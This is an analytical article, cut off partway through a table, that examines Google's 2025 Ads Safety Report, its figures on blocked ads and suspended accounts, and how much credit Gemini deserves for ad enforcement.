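# Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report: Gemini and the 8.3 Billion Blocked Ads

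## What Google announced and how an ad is reviewed

Google's yearly Ads Safety Report describes how the company enforces its advertising rules on Search, YouTube and the other sites and apps that carry its ads. The 2025 edition came out on 16 April 2026, with a blog post by Keerat Sharma, Google's vice president for ads privacy and safety. According to the report, Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and suspended more than 24.9 million advertiser accounts. It stopped over 99% of those ads before anyone saw them. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, compared the 8.3 billion figure with 5.1 billion in 2024.

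In Google's post, *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, Sharma gives much of the credit to Gemini, the company's family of large language models. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on very large amounts of it. It can follow written instructions, such as to read an ad and judge whether the offer is plausible. Older filters looked for particular words. Google claims that Gemini infers what an advertiser intends from the ad and from signals like the account's age and the pattern of its campaigns.

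Mir reports in *Google used Gemini to block 8.3 billion ads in 2025* that Sharma said at a briefing that Google had rethought ad safety "from a ground-up perspective" instead of adding Gemini to the old system. That may well be true, but Google has given no figure for how the old system would have performed on the same ads, so we have only the company's word for how much of the change is due to Gemini.

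### From a new account to the auction

When a small shop opens an account to advertise hiking boots on Google Search, Google may ask it to verify its identity. According to Google's *Advertiser verification*, every advertiser will eventually have to go through this check. For now, Google selects which accounts to verify, for instance because they advertise financial services or look suspicious. The tasks listed in Google's *Tasks required for Advertiser verification* range from confirming a phone number to sending a photo ID and a video selfie. Google pauses accounts that miss their verification deadline, but accounts without a deadline can run ads unverified.

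Next the shop submits its creative (the ad's text, images or video). Review starts automatically and restarts after every edit. It covers the headline, description, keywords, images, video and landing page, which is the page that opens when someone clicks the ad. According to Google's *List of ad policies*, most reviews finish within one business day, but Google now checks most new Responsive Search Ads, its main text format, as soon as they are submitted.

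Classifiers, programs that sort items into classes, do much of this work by separating ads that break a rule from ads that do not. Human reviewers judge a set of ads, and Google's enforcement software learns to reproduce their judgments. According to Google's *What happens if you violate our policies*, the software blocks some violations by itself and passes cases that need context to trained staff, whose decisions then help train the next version. Both the software and the staff can use evidence from outside the ad, including user complaints, consumer reviews and warnings from regulators. Google does not say there which of these jobs Gemini now does.

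The shop's ad gets one of three labels. "Eligible" means it can run. "Disapproved" means it can't run anywhere until the shop fixes it or wins an appeal. "Eligible (limited)" means the ad complies with the rules but can appear only in some places, to some ages or on some devices. An ad for a casino that holds Google's gambling certificate is one example. Google separately counted more than 4.8 billion ads that it restricted in 2025.

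An approved ad still has to compete for a place on the page. When someone searches for hiking boots, Google collects the ads whose keywords match and, before comparing bids, removes those that it has disapproved or that target another country. It then ranks the rest using a formula called Ad Rank. Google's *The ad auction* explains that Ad Rank combines the advertiser's bid with the quality of the ad and the website, the context of the search and a few other factors.

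In situations where ads often cause problems, Google also caps the impressions (single showings of an ad) of advertisers it does not consider "qualified". It weighs the account's maturity, its compliance record and user reports about it. A new shop whose search ads mention other companies' brands could be capped even if Google has not disapproved any of its ads.

### Once people can see the ad

A person who sees the boot ad can open a small menu beside it to find the advertiser's name and location. Google's *Ads transparency* describes the "verified" or "unverified" badge shown with these details and the Ads Transparency Center, a public archive where anyone can look up an advertiser and the ads it has run. People can report an ad from either the menu or the archive, and Courington (2026), in *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams*, asked holiday shoppers to do so.

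Google says it acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024. It didn't publish the number of reports or the share that led to a removal. atomic14's *Why is Google still serving dodgy ads?* (2026) is a developer's account of reporting a YouTube ad disguised as an iPhone "Storage Full" alert after clicking it by accident. The developer reported the ad twice, and Google replied both times that it was fine. When the developer showed the ad to Gemini, the model flagged it as deceptive within seconds. One case can't establish how often Google gets reports wrong, but it shows that having a capable model doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

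Google can also re-review an approved ad if its systems flag the ad, its landing page or its account. This typically takes up to 48 hours. The current version of Google's *About the ad review process* describes re-reviews, but the April 2026 version did not. Between the two versions, an advertiser named Anthony Higman noticed the new label, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Under Re-Review Label Status* (2026) included his screenshot. The label in the screenshot described the ad as "serving to a limited audience", whereas according to Google's help page, an ad under re-review does not serve at all. Advertisers cannot appeal a re-review, only a disapproval or suspension that results from it.

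### Penalties and appeals

Google blocks an ad if it disapproves the ad before its first impression and removes it if the disapproval comes later. The advertiser's account stays open in both cases.

Suspension closes the account, and there are three routes to it:

- For what Google calls an egregious violation, one that is unlawful or does significant harm, it suspends the account at once and without warning.
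- For other violations that can lead to suspension, it sends a warning at least seven days ahead.
- For repeat offenses under a list of policies that includes tobacco, clickbait and misleading ad design, it counts strikes. Google's *About enforcement procedures for repeat violations* sets out the ladder: a warning, a three-day hold on all ads, a seven-day hold if the advertiser breaks the same rule again within 90 days, and suspension if it happens once more within another 90.

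When Google suspends an advertiser's account, it also closes related accounts, such as those that share a payment method, and automatically suspends new ones that the same advertiser opens. The number of suspended accounts can therefore be higher than the number of suspended advertisers.

The boot shop can appeal a disapproval from inside its account, either by disputing the decision or by saying that it has fixed the ad. Google reinstates suspended accounts only in "compelling circumstances", such as a mistake of its own, and it makes some advertisers verify their identity first. An advertiser that Google can't verify after three attempts loses the right to appeal. An advertiser whose appeal fails can file another.

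All of this concerns advertisers, who pay for ads. Google has separate rules for publishers, the sites and apps that earn money by carrying those ads. Google's *Malware or unwanted software*, for example, forbids publishers from placing Google's ads on screens that contain malicious software. When a page breaks the publisher rules, Google stops or limits advertising on it, but the page stays on the web. Separately from the 8.3 billion blocked ads, Google blocked or restricted ads on more than 480 million web pages in 2025 and took action against more than 245,000 publisher sites.

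### What the rules forbid

People who hear of billions of bad ads tend to think of fraud. Some of the rules are about fraud, and many are not.

Google's *Misrepresentation* policy is the closest to what people usually call a scam. It forbids advertisers from pretending to be backed by a brand or government body, and Google immediately suspends accounts that do this. It also covers milder tricks, such as ads designed to look like system notifications. The fake storage alert looks like a clear case of this, which Google penalizes through its strike system.

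Google's *Abusing the ad network* policy covers malware and attempts to fool ad review. One such attempt is cloaking, where a website shows Google one page and visitors another, which makes review harder for both people and machines. Google's *Circumventing systems* gives the example of a site that shows clothing to Google and sells guns to everyone else.

Personalization rules govern whom an ad can target. Under Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising*, an advertiser in a sensitive category can't use audiences it built itself, such as an uploaded customer list. Google's *Health in personalized advertising* lists diabetes treatment among its examples. A clinic with a truthful ad for a good diabetes treatment would break the rule by targeting its own patient list, but could comply by switching to one of Google's ready-made audiences. In the United States and Canada, advertisers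 of housing, jobs and consumer finance also can't target by age or gender.

Trademark cases usually start with a complaint from the trademark owner. Google's *Trademarks* policy allows resellers such as the boot shop to name the brands they sell. After a complaint, though, Google would restrict a rival bootmaker that used one of those names in its ad. The rival could still use the name as a keyword to show its ad to people searching for that brand.

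The legal requirements family covers the local law of every place an ad targets. Much of Google's *Legal requirements* is about trade sanctions. A campaign aimed at Iran or Cuba breaks the rules whatever it sells.

An ad that breaks any of these rules is a policy-violating ad. Google says 602 million of the ads it removed violated the policies "most closely associated with scams".

### Why rare violations produce false alarms

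A filter that looks for particular words is easy to get around. "Lose 10 kg in a week" and "Drop 22 pounds in seven days" make the same promise but share only the word "in". A program can catch such rewordings by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for texts or images so that items with similar content get similar lists. If Google has already disapproved the first ad, the program can find the second by searching for ads with similar embeddings. A match is only a hint that an ad breaks the rules, because a news article about weight-loss scams might also have a similar embedding.

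Every such method makes two kinds of mistake, which are measured by recall and precision. Recall is the share of rule-breaking ads that the classifier flags, so a classifier with low recall lets bad ads through. Precision is the share of flagged ads that really break the rule, and honest advertisers are penalized when precision is low.

Suppose that 1 ad in 100 breaks a rule, and that a classifier is right 95% of the time on good and bad ads alike. Out of 10,000 ads it produces this:

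| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad ads | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good ads | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All ads | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Recall is 95%, but precision is 95 out of 590, or about 16%, so roughly five of every six flagged ads are good. The classifier is as accurate on good ads as on bad ones, but there are 99 times as many good ads for it to misjudge. If only 1 ad in 1,000 were bad, precision would drop to about 2%. Overall accuracy hides this problem because, with 1 bad ad in 100, a program that approved every ad would catch no bad ads and still be 99% accurate.

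To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 10 of the 9,900 good ads, instead of the current 495. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging an ad would raise precision, but it would also let more bad ads through. A second review would help too. If a second reviewer, also right 95% of the time, checks the 590 flagged ads, about 90 bad ads and 25 good ones remain flagged, and precision rises to 78%. This assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but they would probably make the same mistake on a cloaked website.

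Google's report contains no precision or recall figure for the system as a whole. Its 99% is a share of the bad ads Google found, so it isn't recall, which would also require a count of the bad ads Google missed. Courington's statement that Gemini helped block "over 99% of policy-violating ads" before they ran can make the figure look like recall.

The rarity of violations matters much less once a user has reported an ad. If half of all reported ads were bad, the same classifier would reach 95% precision on them. The true share could be well below half, because people also report ads that merely irritate them, but it is surely higher than among ads in general. Rarity is therefore a poor excuse for approving the fake storage alert twice.

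## What the 8.3 billion figure counts

Google counts the 8.3 billion ads it blocked or removed separately from the ads it restricted, the advertiser accounts it suspended and the publishers it penalized. It also reports how many ads and how many accounts were linked to scams. The totals are minimums because the report puts a plus sign after each one.

| Google's count for 2025 | Total | Linked to scams |
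|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | 8.3 billion | 602 million |
| Ads restricted | 4.8 billion | not published |
| Advertiser accounts suspended | 24.9 million | 4 million |
| Web pages blocked or restricted | 480 million | not published |
| Publisher sites penalized | 245,000 | not published |

The report doesn't include the number of ads that advertisers submitted, so nobody outside Google can work out what share of them the company blocked.

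Each ad counts separately, and a scammer with the right software can submit the same offer in thousands of versions. In AdNews' *Sexual content is the top reason ads are being removed from Google*, Google describes "automated attacks" that are growing in volume. If Google catches 10,000 versions of one scam ad, its total could rise by 10,000. The total therefore depends on how many bad ads people submit as well as how good Google is at stopping them.

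Some of the blocked ads may also have followed Google's policies. Search Engine Land reports that advertisers in the UK and the US received alerts about bulk disapprovals and could find nothing wrong with their ads. Google doesn't say whether it subtracts an ad from the total when it reverses a disapproval.

### Which rules the ads broke

Google reports how many ads it blocked or removed under each of 16 policies. Eight of these policies also appear in its list of restrictions. The figures below are in millions of ads. A dash means Google published no number.

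| Policy | Blocked or removed | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing the ad network | 1,290 | – |
| Personalization violations | 755 | – |
| Legal requirements | 646.7 | 504.4 |
| Misrepresentation | 421.5 | – |
| Trademark | 372.7 | – |
| Dating and companionship | 354.2 | 65.1 |
| Financial services | 327.8 | 273.4 |
| Sexual content | 321 | 72.6 |
| Gambling and games | 270.7 | 123.9 |
| Copyright | 229.4 | 123 |
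| Inappropriate content | 147 | – |
| Healthcare and medicines | 87.8 | 119.3 |
| Alcohol | 20.6 | 52.4 |
| Enabling dishonest behavior | 13.1 | – |
| Dangerous products or services | 13.1 | – |
| Counterfeit goods | 0.5 | – |
| *Sum of the listed policies* | *5,271* | *1,334* |
| *Google's total* | *8,300* | *4,800* |

The largest category, abusing the ad network, includes malware and cloaking, but also much less serious violations. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Policy Disapproves Ads Pointing To Sites With Manual Actions*, Google announced that from December 2024 this policy would also cover ads for websites that its staff had removed from Search for spam. Most of these removals are penalties for trying to manipulate search results. A furniture shop removed for this reason would also lose its ads, even if its products were fine.

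Google blocked 755 million ads for breaking its personalization rules, more than it blocked for anything it links to scams. The clinic's ad for diabetes treatment would be among them. Google also blocked more ads under legal requirements, which include trade sanctions, than for scams.

Google restricted more ads than it blocked under only two policies, alcohol and healthcare. That makes sense, because many places allow these ads as long as the advertiser has a license or avoids targeting minors. Google blocked more than four ads for sexual content for every one it restricted.

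News coverage often left out these distinctions. The headline of MediaPost's *Google Used AI To Help It Block 8.3B Malicious Ads* applies "malicious" to the whole total, and Outlook Business' *Google Blocks Over 483 Mn Bad Ads, Suspends 1.7 Mn Accounts* calls the ads Google removed in India "harmful". Some of these ads surely were malicious or harmful, but a whisky ad that breaks a local rule or an ad that names a competitor's brand isn't malicious.

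### Three billion ads with no listed policy

The counts for the 16 policies add up to about 5.27 billion ads, which is 3 billion short of Google's total. Yet Google says in a note to the report that the sum may be larger than the number of ads, because one ad can break several policies.

This overlap makes the gap bigger. If Google blocks an ad for a fake casino under both gambling and misrepresentation, the ad counts twice in the 5.27 billion but only once in the 8.3 billion. The listed policies therefore account for at most 5.27 billion different ads, and for fewer if any ad broke two of them. That leaves at least 3 billion ads, more than a third of the total, under no listed policy. If the ads in the list broke an average of 1.5 listed policies each, the list would cover only 3.5 billion different ads and leave out 4.8 billion.

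Google doesn't say what these ads did wrong. The breakdown leaves out its editorial and technical requirements, which forbid things like gimmicky capitalization and landing pages that don't work. These mistakes are easy to make and easy for software to detect, so they may well explain much of the gap. If so, a large part of the 8.3 billion would be ads with formatting errors and broken links.

The gap is even wider for restricted ads. The eight listed policies account for at most 1.33 billion of the 4.8 billion, which leaves at least 72% unexplained.

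In Google's breakdown for publishers, by contrast, the nine categories of web pages add up to 481 million, which fits the total of "480M+". Sexual content makes up 409 million of those pages, or about 85%.

### The scam figures

The 602 million ads that Google links to scams are about 7% of all the ads it blocked or removed. Google's *2024 Ads Safety Report* uses the same wording for 415 million ads, about 8% of that year's total. About 16% of the accounts Google suspended in 2025 were linked to scams.

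The share is probably higher for accounts because an advertiser that impersonates a bank loses its account, while one that misuses a trademark usually loses only the ad.

The scam figure covers more than the misrepresentation category, which accounts for only 421.5 million ads. Even if all of those were scam-related, at least 180 million more would have to come from other policies, which Google doesn't name. PPC Land describes the scam group as fraudulent financial offers, fake goods and impersonation of brands. But Google blocked only about half a million ads under its counterfeit goods policy, and enabling dishonest behavior adds 13.1 million at most. Most of the remaining 180 million must therefore come from one of the larger categories, such as financial services or abusing the ad network, or from a policy that isn't in the list.

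The 602 million figure counts ads that broke certain rules, and Google didn't establish that each one was a fraud. Some may have come from honest businesses that exaggerated. The figure could also miss some scams, for instance if Google blocked a cloaked website for cloaking and never looked into what it was selling. Adding together all the ads blocked for misrepresentation, abusing the ad network, counterfeit goods and dishonest behavior gives a rough upper estimate of 1.73 billion, or 21% of the total. That certainly overstates the fraud under those four policies, but it leaves out any fraud in the other categories or among the 3 billion unexplained ads.

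Google also doesn't count how many of the ads were made with AI. A spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that enforcement depends on which policy an ad violates and that many AI-generated ads come from legitimate businesses. This approach to enforcement is reasonable, but it means readers can't tell from the report whether AI-made scams are growing, even though Google presents them as a main reason for needing Gemini.

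### The country figures

Google published separate summaries for 14 markets, and the table shows four of them. The American numbers come from MediaPost, the Indian numbers from Outlook Business, and the European Union and Australian numbers from Google's summaries.

| Market | Ads blocked or removed | Accounts suspended | Ads per suspended account |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7 billion | 3.3 million | about 515 |
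| European Union | 1.6 billion | 2 million | about 800 |
| India | 483.7 million | 1.7 million | about 285 |
| Australia | 438.6 million | 594,000 | about 740 |
| World | 8.3 billion | 24.9 million | about 333 |

The last column is only a ratio of the two totals, because many blocked ads belong to accounts that stayed open.

Australia's total is nearly as large as India's, although India has about 50 times as many people. Australians may attract more ads per person because they are worth more to advertisers, including dishonest ones. The way Google assigns ads to countries may also explain the totals, but the summaries don't describe it. If Google goes by where an ad was meant to run, an ad aimed at both Americans and Australians could count once in each country, and adding up the country totals would count some ads more than once.

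The most common violations also differ by place. Abusing the ad network comes first in both the United States and the EU. Trademark is second in the EU but isn't among the American top five. In Australia, sexual content is first, dating is second, and misrepresentation is fifth. Google publishes these rankings without numbers, so they don't show how common scams are in any of these places.

### Two versions of the 99% claim

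Google's report has two sentences about the share of ads it stopped early, and they mean different things. The first says that of the 8.3 billion ads Google blocked or removed, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. The second doesn't mention that total and says that Google blocked over 99% of "policy-violating ads" before they ran. Google's blog post also uses the broader wording.

Taken literally, the broader wording is a claim about recall, and Google has published nothing that would support it.

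Even among the bad ads that Google found, up to 83 million (1% of 8.3 billion) could have reached at least one person before Google removed them. The real number is lower if the "over 99%" that Google says it stopped before anyone saw them was, say, 99.8%.

The true catch rate is the number of bad ads stopped before anyone saw them, divided by all bad ads, found and missed:

catch rate = (0.99 × 8.3 billion) ÷ (8.3 billion + missed ads)

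| Bad ads that Google missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 100 million | 98% |
| 1 billion | 88% |
| 5 billion | 62% |

These are illustrations, and nobody outside Google knows which row is closest to the truth. Google's 99% would be the same in all four.

The narrower number is also an odd measure of success, because looking harder for bad ads among those already running can only lower it. A company that reviewed every ad once and never looked at it again would score 100%, because it would never remove an ad that had already run. If Google had found another 400 million bad ads that people had already seen, its figure would have dropped from 99% to about 94%, even though the public would have been better off. According to Mir, Sharma called the 99% threshold the company's "North Star" and said there was room to improve on it. If Google's teams do aim to raise it, they have a reason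 not to look too hard at ads they have already approved.

The 99% figure covers all policy violations, and scams may be overrepresented in the remaining 1% because scammers try to hide from Google's reviewers, unlike a casino that forgot to get a certificate. In the worst case, all 83 million ads that people saw were scams, which would be about 14% of the 602 million scam ads. That is unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out.

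Google could estimate how much it misses by having trained reviewers check a random sample of the ads people see. It already does something similar for YouTube, where it publishes an estimate of the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, but the ads report includes no such estimate.

### How much credit Gemini deserves

Sources differ on who stopped the 99%. The report says "we" did, and Google's blog post credits "our systems". Courington writes that Gemini "helped", while the Associated Press story in Newsday says Gemini caught the ads itself.

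Google says the models are supposed to consider an ad's context as well as its content. Suppose a bank and a fraudster both advertise a savings account, and the fraudster has copied the bank's text. A filter that checks only the ad can't tell them apart. PPC Land says they differ in context, such as the payment history, the age of the website's domain and the pattern of account activity. Sharma made a similar point at the briefing Mir attended, saying that a brand-new site with no reputation and a suspicious call to action may look like a scam when the system considers these signs together.

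This is a sensible way to catch fraud, but much of it doesn't require a language model. Simpler machine learning programs can also use an account's age or payment history, and Google says its teams "have long used advanced AI" against scammers. A language model's most obvious advantage is that it can read the ad and the landing page and judge whether the offer makes sense. Google doesn't say how much of the improvement came from that and how much from better use of account data.

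The 2025 Ads Safety Report says that the models analyze "hundreds of billions of signals". That is roughly two dozen to a hundred signals per blocked ad, and fewer per ad if we include the ads that Google approved. Google doesn't define a signal or give the period over which it counted them.

The best test would be to run the old and new systems on the same random sample of ads and have people check the ads that got different results. Without published results from such a test, we can only compare 2025 with 2024, which is a poor substitute. Google was already using language models in 2024, when, according to PPC Land, it made more than 50 improvements to them. Google also changed its policies 35 times in 2025, and scammers were using AI to produce more ads. Any of these could have raised the number of blocked ads above the 5.1 billion in 2024.

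According to Google, instant review reached a majority of new Responsive Search Ads only "by the end of last year", and other formats did not have it yet. Many of the year's 8.3 billion blocked ads must therefore have gone through slower checks, although Gemini may have been used in those too.

Identity checks also help keep out harmful ads. Sharma said that verified advertisers account for more than 90% of the ads people see on Google, and Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* puts the share in Australia at 98%. Verification can discourage scammers from submitting ads, and the 8.3 billion figure doesn't include ads that were never submitted. Google also has thousands of people working on ad policy and enforcement.

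Google gives a figure for AI's share of enforcement only for publishers. Its "AI-driven enforcement systems" contributed to action on 467 million of the 480 million web pages it penalized, or 97%. Google calls this a "detection rate", but it doesn't account for the pages that Google missed. "AI-driven" could also include software much older than Gemini.

It is quite plausible that Gemini improved ad review, since language models are good at judging whether an offer is credible, but the report doesn't show by how much. The fake storage alert that atomic14 reported shows why "Gemini-powered" is a vague label. The chatbot that recognized the ad as deceptive and the review system that approved it may both contain a Gemini model, but they don't have the same instructions or information.

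### VAB's objection

In September 2026 the Video Advertising Bureau (VAB), a trade group for television advertising, published an analysis of Google's numbers. According to MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026), VAB said Google attracts many scammers and is arguably a less safe place to advertise than television. VAB also objected that Google hasn't reported how long the scam ads ran or how many people saw them.

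VAB has an interest in this because its members, which include NBCUniversal and ESPN, compete with Google for advertisers' money. When VAB criticized YouTube in 2025, Tubefilter's *A TV ad group wants YouTube to clean up its slop* (2025) advised readers to be skeptical of its report for this reason.

Still, the objection about missing data is correct. The report has no figures on how long ads ran or how many impressions they got, which matter more than the number of ads. If 83 million bad ads ran before Google removed them, people would have seen bad ads 830 million times at 10 impressions per ad, or 830 billion times at 10,000 per ad. Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google's transparency tool, even after they're reported* describes a single deceptive ad with 14.5 million impressions.

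Google evidently has this kind of data, because it charges advertisers for impressions and clicks. It also publishes some of this data for videos. VAB's 2025 analysis of YouTube's transparency reports showed that more than half of the videos YouTube removed had at least one view. That share is far higher than the 1% for ads, but the comparison is unfair to YouTube's moderators, since ads normally go through review before they run and most videos don't.

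The MediaPost summary of the 2026 analysis includes no response from Google. A Google spokesperson did tell reporters, in response to the 2025 report on YouTube, that the company's "regular transparency reporting gives advertisers confidence", but that doesn't address the missing figures for ads.

VAB's case that television is safer is weaker. A large number of blocked ads can't show that Google is unsafe, because by that measure a platform that blocked nothing would look perfectly safe. In 2025 VAB's chief executive, Sean Cunningham, argued that the growing number of attacks on YouTube must mean that some were succeeding. Attackers probably wouldn't continue if nothing ever got through, but when software makes each attempt almost free, even a tiny success rate can be worth the effort. To show that television is safer, VAB would need to compare how often viewers see fraudulent ads on television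 and on Google's platforms, and the summary gives no such figure for either.

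## Why suspensions fell while blocked ads rose

Google blocked or removed 63% more ads in 2025 than in 2024 but suspended 36% fewer advertiser accounts. If the only change had been more bad advertisers, both numbers should have gone up.

The table compares the last four years. *Our 2022 Ads Safety Report* (Borgia, 2023) gives Google's totals for 2022, and *Our 2023 Ads Safety Report* (Lennox, 2024) gives most of those for 2023. The number of ads restricted in 2023 comes from that year's edition of Google's *Ads Safety Report*, and the 2024 column comes from Google's *Ads Safety Report 2024*.

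| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | 5.2 billion | 5.5 billion | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Ads restricted | 4.3 billion | 6.9 billion | 9.1 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Advertiser accounts suspended | 6.7 million | 12.7 million | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |
| Publisher pages blocked or restricted | 1.5 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.3 billion | 480 million |
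| Publisher sites penalized | 143,000 | 395,000 | 220,000 | 245,000 |
| *Blocked ads per suspended account* | *776* | *433* | *130* | *333* |

In 2024, unusually, suspensions tripled while blocked ads fell slightly. In 2025 the number of blocked ads per suspended account went about two-thirds of the way back to its 2023 level. Suspensions fell from their 2024 peak, but Google still suspended almost twice as many accounts as in 2023 and nearly four times as many as in 2022.

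Google's 2024 report partly explains the peak. That year Google worked on catching fraud during account setup, using signs such as business impersonation and illegitimate payment details. It suspended "the vast majority" of the 39.2 million accounts before they showed any ads. An account suspended this early adds one to the suspensions but may add nothing to the blocked ads, which would explain why the ratio dropped to 130.

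Most of the fall in suspensions in 2025 was among accounts that Google doesn't link to scams. Scam-related suspensions fell from 5 million to 4 million, while all other suspensions fell from about 34 million to 21 million. Over the same period, the number of ads Google removed under scam-related policies rose by 45%.

Blocked ads also jumped before Google launched Gemini in 2023. According to Borgia, Google removed 2 billion more ads in 2022 than in 2021, a rise of roughly 60%. A jump as large as the one in 2025 can therefore happen without Gemini.

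The publisher figures are just as erratic. Google blocked or restricted ads on 820 million fewer pages in 2025, almost entirely because the number of those pages with sexual content fell from 1.2 billion to 409 million. Google doesn't explain that drop, and AI was involved in 97% of page enforcement in both years.

### Blocking the ad instead of the account

Google's 2025 report doesn't mention that suspensions fell. Sharma came closest to explaining the drop at the briefing Mir attended, saying that Google can now work "at a much more granular level, at the creative level". This means it can block a bad ad and leave the rest of the account alone. EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports that Sharma said this approach and more advertiser verification had helped reduce wrongful suspensions.

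Blocking individual ads instead of suspending accounts could raise the number of blocked ads and lower the number of suspensions, even if advertisers behaved as before. Suppose a supplement seller submits ten ads a day, three of which make forbidden health claims. If Google suspends the account on the first day, it records one suspension and three blocked ads. If it blocks only the bad ads and leaves the account open, after 30 days it records 90 blocked ads and no suspensions.

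Blocking individual ads instead of suspending the account is clearly better for an honest seller who misunderstood the rules, because the seller's other ads keep running. But it also helps a dishonest seller, who can keep submitting ads. If review misses 1% of bad ads, a seller who submits 90 of them will get about one through on average.

Google can't always block an ad without suspending the advertiser. *Egregious violation* (Rijo, 2026) lists the policies that lead to immediate suspension when broken, including those on impersonation, cloaking, malicious software, counterfeit goods and trade sanctions. Blocking individual ads instead of suspending accounts should therefore mostly spare advertisers with milder violations. That fits the figures, since scam-related suspensions fell by only 20% and other suspensions by 39%.

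This explanation fits less well with Google's statement that "the vast majority" of the accounts it suspended in 2024 had never shown an ad. If that means at least 80%, then at most 7.8 million of them had shown one. Suspensions fell by 14.3 million in 2025, so at least 6.5 million of that drop must have come from accounts that Google would have closed before they showed an ad. Blocking single ads can explain that part of the drop only if those accounts had submitted ads for Google to block.

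Google introduced the cap on impressions, a milder option than suspension, in November 2023 as what Lennox calls a "get-to-know-you" period. Osmundson (2026) reports in *Google's Limited Ad Serving Update Raises Questions About Advertiser Qualification* that Google expanded the policy in June 2026 with new signals from user reports and advertiser identity. Because capped advertisers aren't suspended, wider use of caps could lower the number of suspensions.

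Verification could also reduce suspensions by discouraging fraudsters from opening accounts. But fewer fraudsters should also mean fewer bad ads, and Google blocked far more ads in 2025. There is also little evidence that verification expanded that year. Sharma's figure of over 90% of ads coming from verified advertisers already appeared in Google's 2024 report. The true share could have risen, for example from 91% to 98%, and still be described as "over 90%", but Google hasn't reported an increase.

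### Other explanations that fit the totals

The rise in blocked ads may have come entirely from advertisers submitting more bad ads. If Google caught the same share of bad ads in both years, a 63% increase in bad ads would produce the totals it reported.

Google says scammers now use AI to mass-produce ads. This could increase the number of ads without increasing the number of accounts.

Fraudsters may also have opened fewer accounts. Borgia describes a campaign around the end of 2022 in which scammers created thousands of accounts to spread malware while posing as popular software brands. When software opens accounts in bulk, a change of tactics by a few large groups can noticeably change the yearly total. Google may also have become better at refusing fraudsters at sign-up, which would reduce suspensions because there would be fewer fraudulent accounts to suspend.

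Google also changed how it counts. The 2025 breakdown lists "Dating and companionship" as a separate category, which the 2024 one did not, and the number of restricted ads almost halved. PPC Land suggests that Google now blocks some ads it would previously have restricted, though Google hasn't said this. Moving 3.2 billion ads from the restricted total to the blocked total would account for the whole rise in blocked ads.

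The breakdown by policy gives this idea little support. Of the seven policies listed for restricted ads in both years, six had more restrictions in the second year. For gambling, restrictions rose from 109 million to 124 million while blocked ads rose from 146 million to 271 million. Nearly all of the fall in restricted ads must therefore have come from the billions that Google doesn't assign to any listed policy. Reclassification could have happened there, but nobody outside Google can check.

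The suspension total might also include accounts that never ran a bad ad. Google's help page on suspensions lists other reasons, including unpaid balances, chargebacks, promotional code abuse, underage users and hijacked accounts. Google doesn't say whether the 24.9 million includes accounts suspended for these reasons.

The most likely explanation is that the wave of early suspensions in 2024 subsided, the remaining bad advertisers each submitted more ads, and Google became more willing to block an ad without suspending the account. Google could do much to settle the question by publishing how many ads were submitted and how many accounts it suspended before their first ad.

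### Judging the advertiser as well as the ad

Google says it can now be gentler with honest advertisers because Gemini can detect intent. It hasn't publicly explained how the 2025 system does this, but a two-page paper by some of its engineers describes what looks like an early version. In *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, Wallace, Dogra and colleagues (2024) used a language model to assess advertisers instead of single ads.

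Their reason was that a single ad often lacks context. "Come and see our nudes" would look bad in an ad for a massage parlor but innocent in one for an art museum. A reviewer who knows the advertiser can tell the difference, but there are too many advertisers for people to check them all. Inconsistent decisions also help bad advertisers, who submit many similar ads hoping some will get through.

The method has four steps:

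1. Google selects advertisers whose ads its ordinary classifiers may be flagging too often. Running the language model on every advertiser would cost too much.
2. Software builds a content profile of each one. An advertiser can have thousands of ads, so the profile uses only the most relevant ones, those that already have a label and those that Google is known to have flagged by mistake. It adds information about targeting, the website's domain and, where available, the advertiser's entry in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about companies, people and places.
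3. The software puts the profile into a prompt together with a description of the policy, including examples of what does and doesn't break it.
4. The model summarizes the advertiser, describes its products and decides whether it is violating the policy. It can also draw on whatever it learned about the brand in training.

The engineers used Gemini 1.0 Ultra without training it for this task. They labeled several hundred advertisers by hand and divided them into three groups. They used two groups to improve the prompt, sorting the model's mistakes into types and rewriting the instructions that were too vague. After two rounds, they tested the final prompt on the third group.

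The model classified 95% of the advertisers correctly. Wallace and colleagues also report 97% precision and 95% recall for finding *good* advertisers, which means that 97% of the advertisers the model cleared were good, and that it cleared 95% of the good ones. The engineers say the method can easily be extended to finding bad advertisers, but they didn't test that.

The test was small. If the third group contained 100 advertisers, a result of 95% would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 89% to 98%. The test also covered only one policy, "Non-Family Safe", which the engineers chose because it produces many false alarms.

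Fraud is harder to judge this way because if a scammer's ads and website look honest, a profile built from them will too. Relying on what the model already knows about a brand helps famous companies, which probably need it least, but doesn't help new businesses.

### How weak signals add up

Evidence that is harder to fake helps against people who lie. *ALF* (Rajagopalan, Vronsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an advertiser with a new account, ads for a well-known brand and one declined card payment. Each of these is usually innocent, but together they strongly suggest fraud.

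A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 1 new advertiser in 100 is a fraudster and that four signs are more common among fraudsters than among honest advertisers:

| Sign | Fraudsters with it | Honest advertisers with it | Ratio | Chance of fraud from this sign alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account less than a month old | 60% | 15% | 4 | 4% |
| Domain less than a month old | 50% | 5% | 10 | 9% |
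| Ads naming a well-known brand | 40% | 5% | 8 | 7% |
| One declined card payment | 30% | 6% | 5 | 5% |

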